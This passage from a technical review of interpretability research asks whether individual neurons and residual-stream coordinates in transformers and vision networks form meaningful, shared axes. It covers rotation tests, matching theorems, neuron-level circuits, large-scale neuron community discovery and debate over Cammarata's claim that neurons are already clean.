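| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.589 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.583 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.598 |

Single units therefore track these properties better than random mixtures of units do. Within grammar, the advantage tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural rules, such as those for quantifiers.

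The last column shows how much better other axes can do. For a single property, the best rotation points an axis along the direction that best predicts it, much as a regression would. One rotation did as well for all the sets together as separate rotations did for each. This is not very surprising, because the sets contain only 23 properties and every model has at least 768 coordinates, so one rotation can give each property its own axis if their directions are roughly perpendicular. The comparison shows that the models represent these properties along directions that mostly don't coincide with units, but it doesn't show that the models have one correct set of axes.

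De Varda and colleagues also predicted each property from all the units at once and measured the kurtosis of the regression weights. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in a few units in the native basis than under random rotations. This overlaps with the matching result, because if a few units hold most of the information about a property, the best of them will correlate strongly with it and a regression will rely on them. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a sparse readout reduces interference between properties, but did not test this.

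### How to read a small, consistent gap

If the axes were arbitrary, native and rotated scores would differ only by chance, so a reliable gap of 0.02 is enough to reject that view. The gap doesn't justify treating every unit as meaningful, because the matched units have little in common and most of what they share remains after rotation.

The consistency of the gap is better evidence than the most extreme p-values. When all 12 models show an advantage, the test that treats each model as one observation gives p = 0.0005, the smallest value possible with 12 models. De Varda and colleagues also report p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ for the decline as α increases. These are calculated as if every ordering of the scores across values of α were equally likely. But neighbouring values of α use nearly the same axes, so even a chance difference would often produce a steady rise or fall.

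The gap is also an average over all units, so very different distributions could produce it. If one unit in twenty matched better than its rotated counterpart by 0.4 and the rest had no advantage, the average would be 0.02, and researchers would have good reason to study the units that did better. If every unit had an advantage of 0.02, they would have little reason to study any unit alone. GPT-2's MLP neurons are closer to the first case, since only a small minority of them clearly recurred. For residual coordinates, the distribution of the advantage would be more informative than the average.

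### Weaker results in vision transformers

Chaitanya Kapoor and colleagues (2025) matched individual coordinates of vision transformers, either in the residual stream or in the token that summarises the image, and did not find the privileged axes seen in convolutional networks. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) discuss this result in *Contravariance Theory*. Shah and Khosla cite earlier work by Khosla and colleagues as showing that the residual stream has no privileged axes.

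Shah and Khosla found that native axes can be far from the best ones. They compared ten pairs of vision transformers from the DINOv2 and ViT-MAE families on 20,000 photographs, using a form of soft matching that can also match one layer to a mixture of several. Fitting a rotation for every pair of layers raised the score on new photographs for all ten pairs, and the average rose from 0.37 to 0.70. For the base and huge versions of ViT-MAE, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.79. When they instead matched each layer to a single best layer, fitting a rotation helped in only seven of the ten pairs, so some of the improvement depends on matching all the layers together.

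These figures compare native axes with fitted ones, and de Varda and colleagues found a large gap between the two in language models too. Native axes can be much worse than the best rotation and still slightly better than a random one, so Shah and Khosla's results are consistent with partially canonical axes in language models.

Kapoor and colleagues' result is harder to explain. The axes of vision transformers may be more arbitrary than those of language models, or an advantage as small as 0.02 may be easy to miss without averaging over many rotations and models. Either way, the evidence for shared axes is much stronger for convolutional networks than for the residual stream of any transformer.

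### When a linear match forces the units to match

Yamins and Nayebi proved that, in some cases, the axes of two networks cannot be chosen freely. They consider networks in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's activity, and each unit then applies a nonlinear function to its own sum. These sums are the layer's *inputs*. Two networks, A and B, match *linearly* at a layer if B's inputs can be calculated exactly from A's by weighted sums plus constants, without losing information. This requirement is weak because B's inputs could be any rotation of A's.

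The theorem assumes that A and B match linearly at two adjacent layers and that the task uses the units in the first. A ReLU unit is *used* if its input is positive for some of the task's data points and negative for others, and if the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. Under these assumptions, every used unit in A has its own counterpart in B, whose input is the same apart from scale and possibly sign.

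To see why a rotation cannot satisfy both assumptions, suppose A has two units with inputs z₁ and z₂. B's inputs are the same two numbers turned by 45 degrees, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Now change the stimulus gradually so that A's inputs move from (2, −1) to (2, 1):

| A's inputs | A's outputs after ReLU | B's inputs | B's outputs after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (0.71, −2.12) | (0.71, 0) |
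| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) | (1.41, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2.12, −0.71) | (2.12, 0) |

A's second output stays at zero for the first half of the path and then starts to rise. B's outputs change at a constant rate throughout. No weighted sum of B's outputs can reproduce that bend, so the two networks cannot match linearly at the next layer if A uses its second unit.

The general argument for ReLU takes four steps:

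1. A's inputs at the next layer are piecewise linear functions of its inputs at this one. They bend wherever a used unit's input crosses zero, and nowhere else.
2. The same is true of B. Because the two networks match linearly at this layer, we can locate B's bends in terms of A's inputs.
3. The networks also match linearly at the next layer. Weighted sums that lose no information can neither create nor remove a bend, so both networks must bend in the same places.
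4. The places where one unit's input is zero form a flat surface. If two inputs that are linear functions of the same variables are zero on the same surface, one must be a multiple of the other. The two units therefore match.

Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Because softplus has no sharp bend, the proof uses the gradual bend in each unit's curve, and it shows that matched units must have the same scale.

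### What the theorem requires

In this theory, a task is hard if a network of a given design cannot solve it without using many of a layer's units. If a layer has 1,000 units and no solution uses fewer than 600, at least 60% of A's units must have counterparts in B. The theorem covers only whether units recur, so two matched units could both respond to the same mix of unrelated things.

No two real networks match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows errors. The guaranteed share of matching units falls with the square of the linear mismatch. How much it falls depends on a constant that they don't calculate, so it isn't yet known how closely two particular networks must match for the guarantee to be informative.

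A further theorem assumes a linear match only at the last layer. If two networks' outputs are equivalent in this sense, their units must match in the earlier layers as well. The theorem applies only to *minimal* networks, which have no redundant units, and it excludes some exceptional combinations of weights. Randomly chosen weights would almost never be exceptional, but trained weights are not random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptional combinations, but they leave the question open.

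Real networks seem to meet the conditions only partly. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce measurements from AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. The linear match between networks is close before each nonlinearity and much worse after it. If every unit had a counterpart with the same input up to a positive scale factor, ReLU would preserve the match, because it would zero the same values in both networks. The drop therefore suggests that many units have no such counterpart. Yamins and Nayebi take this as a sign that each network also carries information specific to its seed, which the next layer mostly removes.

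Gurnee and colleagues' finding that few neurons recur across copies of GPT-2 points to the same conclusion. It implies that the copies don't match closely enough, or that the task can be solved without most of those neurons, but it doesn't refute the theorem. GPT-2 also uses a different nonlinearity, GELU, but Yamins and Nayebi expect their argument to extend to it. They argue that large models probably use a moderate or high share of their units, since errors continue to fall as models get larger. That evidence is indirect, and they suggest measuring the share by narrowing layers or removing units.

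### Why residual coordinates are different

The proof depends on bends where a single coordinate crosses zero. MLP neurons produce such bends because each applies its own nonlinearity, so Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that individual neurons should match across transformers that solve a hard task. It also predicts that attention heads should match as whole units, although the coordinates inside a head can still rotate.

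Residual coordinates produce no such bends, and the proof behind SliceGPT shows that one can rotate them without changing any prediction. The original and rotated models match linearly at every layer and have identical MLP neurons, but their residual coordinates differ. Therefore, no theorem based only on what a network computes could require those coordinates to match. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that Kapoor and colleagues looked for privileged axes in the wrong part of the transformer.

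The theory neither predicts nor rules out the small effect that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream. Training could still favour some of the equivalent solutions over others, and Adam is one plausible reason, since its steps depend on the coordinates. De Varda and colleagues suggest how this could make residual coordinates recur across models. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons will respond much as they do, so it may recur in another model if those neurons do.

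If this explanation is right, the residual coordinates that match best across models should be the ones that receive their input from a few recurring neurons, and rotating the MLP neurons of the same models should lower their match by more than 0.02.

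## The return to MLP neurons in 2026

If a transformer has meaningful axes, its MLP neurons are the most likely place to find them, because each neuron has its own nonlinearity. But from 2023, most researchers who wanted interpretable units for language models trained sparse autoencoders instead, because they believed superposition had made the neurons unreadable. By 2026, several groups had returned to studying the neurons.

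Their reasons were partly practical. Researchers have to train a separate SAE for each layer, each SAE reconstructs the layer's activity only approximately, and retraining it gives different latents. Neurons are already part of the model and introduce no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of the MLP block instead of the neurons inside it.

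### Circuits and how to test them

A *circuit* is a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. It consists of nodes, such as neurons or SAE latents, and the connections between them. To test a circuit, researchers fix some nodes at their average activity over a dataset, so that these nodes carry no information about the current sentence.

*Faithfulness* is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit works normally. *Completeness* is the share that remains when the circuit is held fixed and everything else works normally, so lower is better, despite the name. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

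Suppose a model scores "are" 5 points above "is" after "The parents", and the difference falls to 1 point when all nodes are fixed. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the rest of the model alone gives a difference of 1.2, the circuit's completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. Both scores are needed because a faithful circuit may have a backup elsewhere in the network.

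### Two hundred neurons for agreement

Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences that call for a singular or plural verb. The sentences followed four patterns, including "The parents" (are) and "The athlete that the managers" (like), and each was paired with one that called for the other verb form. For each pattern, the researchers ranked nodes by importance on 300 pairs, kept the top ones, and tested them on 40 new pairs.

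Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. The MLP block multiplies its neuron activations h by W_out and adds the resulting output to the residual stream, so both sets of coordinates describe the same contribution.

The choice of axes affects the size of a circuit. Suppose two neurons have activity (1, 0), and their effects on the preference for "are" have weights (1, 0). The first neuron then supplies the total effect of 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both lists become (0.71, 0.71) and each coordinate supplies 0.5, so we need both. The small neuron circuits are therefore good evidence that the neurons' axes matter to the computation. However, this is not a pure rotation test, because W_out also reduces 14,336 neurons to 4,096 coordinates. Random rotations of the neurons themselves would be a better control.

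The result also depends on how one ranks the nodes. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, so testing them one at a time would be very slow. A common shortcut, *integrated gradients*, multiplies the change in a neuron's activity between the paired sentences by the slope of the verb preference with respect to that neuron. It averages the slope over several points between the two activity levels.

Arora and colleagues got better results with *relevance patching* (RelP), which takes the slope from a simplified copy of the model. For each sentence, the copy holds constant the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the activation function. Llama's activation function is xσ(x), where σ(x) rises from 0 to 1. At x = −1.28 its output is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so multiplying x by the slope would attribute nothing to the input. If we hold σ(x) constant at 0.22, the slope becomes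 0.22 and the product is −0.28, which matches the output.

RelP also halves the slopes wherever the model multiplies two quantities. For 2 × 3 = 6, each factor would get a credit of 6 with ordinary slopes, or 12 in total. With halved slopes, each factor gets 3, so the credits add up to the output.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. With RelP, about 200 neurons matched the SAEs, with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP only chose the neurons, and the tests used the original model, so RelP's simplification of the model can't have inflated the scores. But the comparison used one ready-made set of SAEs, and other SAEs might do better.

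### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP identified 257 important neurons. The researchers used a language model's descriptions of the neurons to choose 23 by hand, then sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied the activity of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

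One "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is strong evidence that some individual neurons have roles people can name. It is much weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons in the Texas circuit, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions.

### Different examples, different neurons

The agreement sentences follow fixed patterns, which makes it easier for the same neurons to matter every time. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used five models and a more varied set of six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of neurons, then looked for neurons that made the top 10% in at least half of the task's examples. These shared neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.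 For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the ranking method.

Even 4% is far above chance, since almost no neuron would appear in half the examples if the 10% for each example were chosen at random. The shared neurons were also specific to their task. Removing them lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's shared neurons did.

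The two ranking methods, one of them RelP, often disagreed about which neurons were important. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both. This disagreement is a bigger problem for claims about particular neurons than for the claim that the axes matter. SAE latents don't solve this problem. In Gemma-2-2B, they were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

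### Groups that recur across ten million prompts

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for recurring neurons without choosing the tasks first. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of ten million passages of text, multiply each neuron's activity at the last token by the slope of the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. Keep the five neurons per layer with the largest results, ignoring sign.
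2. Link two neurons if they appear together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons, using six settings that give coarser or finer groups.
4. Test the groups on another ten million passages by setting neurons to zero.

A group of neurons passes the test on a passage if removing the group changes the prediction substantially, and keeping the group while removing almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changes the prediction very little. Removing the group along with those other neurons must also change the prediction, to confirm that the layers matter. A few neurons that are important for more than a fifth of all passages always stay active.

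Shilov's group measured the changes with *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model had been certain of one word, a divergence of 0.053 would mean that the word's probability fell to 95%, and a divergence of 4.99 would mean that it fell to 0.7%.

One group of six neurons, in six layers, makes the model continue with a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the group it is "crucial". On 8,000 passages ending in "an", the median divergences were:

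| Neurons active in the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| All except the group | 4.99 |
| Only the four that always stay active | 3.15 |
| The group and those four | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers are therefore enough to preserve most predictions. The group is also specific to "an", which ended 99.7% of the 20,339 passages on which the full discovered group passed the tests.

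The six neurons in the "an" group can largely substitute for one another. One neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when the other five are removed, but removing only that neuron has almost no effect, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the group. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

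### What the groups leave unexplained

The groups Shilov and colleagues found explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new passages. When a single group has to explain at least twelve layers, coverage falls to 3.3%. In a smaller run using the one-layer standard, the real groups reached 9.9% and groups with shuffled members reached about 3%, so some of the coverage doesn't depend on having found the right groups.

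Nearly 90% of passages have no explanation of this kind, and the explanations for the covered passages are only partial. The tests leave attention, other layers and the processing of earlier tokens intact. A language model sorted the groups by function and assigned 31% of the covered passages to common phrases, such as "each other", and 20% to lowering the probability of particular words. Only 3% went to retrieval and computation, including arithmetic.

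The uncovered passages may involve computations spread over many neurons, but the method could also have missed small groups because it examines only the last token and, at each setting, places a neuron in just one group. The share of the model's behaviour that depends on small groups of neurons could therefore be higher than 10.3%.

### From importance to meaning

A neuron can be important for agreement and still have other meanings. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, French text and dates would look like a plural detector in a test made only of short English sentences about parents and managers. Removing it would damage agreement, and a faithful circuit would include it, but the test would not reveal its responses to French text and dates.

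The "an" group passes a harder test because the millions of passages covered many subjects. But the test applies to the group as a whole, and any neuron in it could also take part in other computations alongside different neurons. To find out what a single neuron means, we need to examine its activity across varied text.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for neurons, SAE latents and the latents of *transcoders*. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates the block's computation instead of reconstructing its activity. As in Heap and colleagues' tests, the score reflects how well a language model's description of a unit predicts its activity. These are the results for a middle layer of each model, where 1 is perfect:

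| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Only the ten most active neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons in a network with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

When only the ten most active neurons are kept, neurons score nearly as well as SAEs, but those ten account for only 16% of the variance in the MLP's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama. When all neurons are included, Gemma's score is closer to the random network's than to the SAE's. The phrase "nearly as interpretable" in the title therefore applies best to a neuron's strongest activity.

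One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind from Gemma without knowing where they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 neurons, 35 SAE latents and 23 transcoder latents. Neurons and SAE latents were about equally interpretable here, but mainly because most of both were hard to interpret.

The methods can find different features even when their scores are similar. Ye and colleagues compared each neuron's output direction in the residual stream with those of the transcoder's latents. Only 527 of 9,216 neurons had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 41% had none above 0.3. The transcoder may have split the neurons' features into simpler ones, or it may have found features that the MLP doesn't use.

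### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues that people have given up on neurons too early. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata returned to a unit of the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as an example of a unit that mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape.

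This explanation can be tested on other images. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Such cases are better evidence for the explanation than its fit to the top images alone. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

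Cammarata's broader explanation is *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the example of a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Superposition, by contrast, would put unrelated patterns on the same neuron. Another neuron seemed to combine "pr" with encoded web addresses and Bengali text, until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words there too.

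The "do it yourself" example supports only part of the argument. The three patterns are understandably connected, so the neuron isn't an arbitrary mixture. But someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. We would still need to list several patterns to predict its activity, and by that standard it remains polysemantic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind similarly objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and thinks that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

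The definition matters for Cammarata's figures too. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated the two ends of a neuron's range as separate "poles". It estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. In the much older GPT-2 XL, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. thezvi warns against reading these figures as a rise from 1.7% to 90%, because they are not directly comparable.

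Better tools probably explain some of the improvement. Shilov and colleagues cite further work at Goodfire in which short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model predicted when those neurons would be strongly active. But a description of a neuron's main role can leave out its weak activity, which may still affect the output when many neurons are weakly active at once. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it.

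A patient auditor with a capable language model might also find a unifying theme in almost anything, just as Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in random mixtures of BERT's columns. To interpret the 90%, we need to know how often the same auditors would find one main function for a random mixture of Qwen's neurons. They should judge neurons and mixtures without knowing which is which, and use their descriptions to predict both weak and strong activations on new text.
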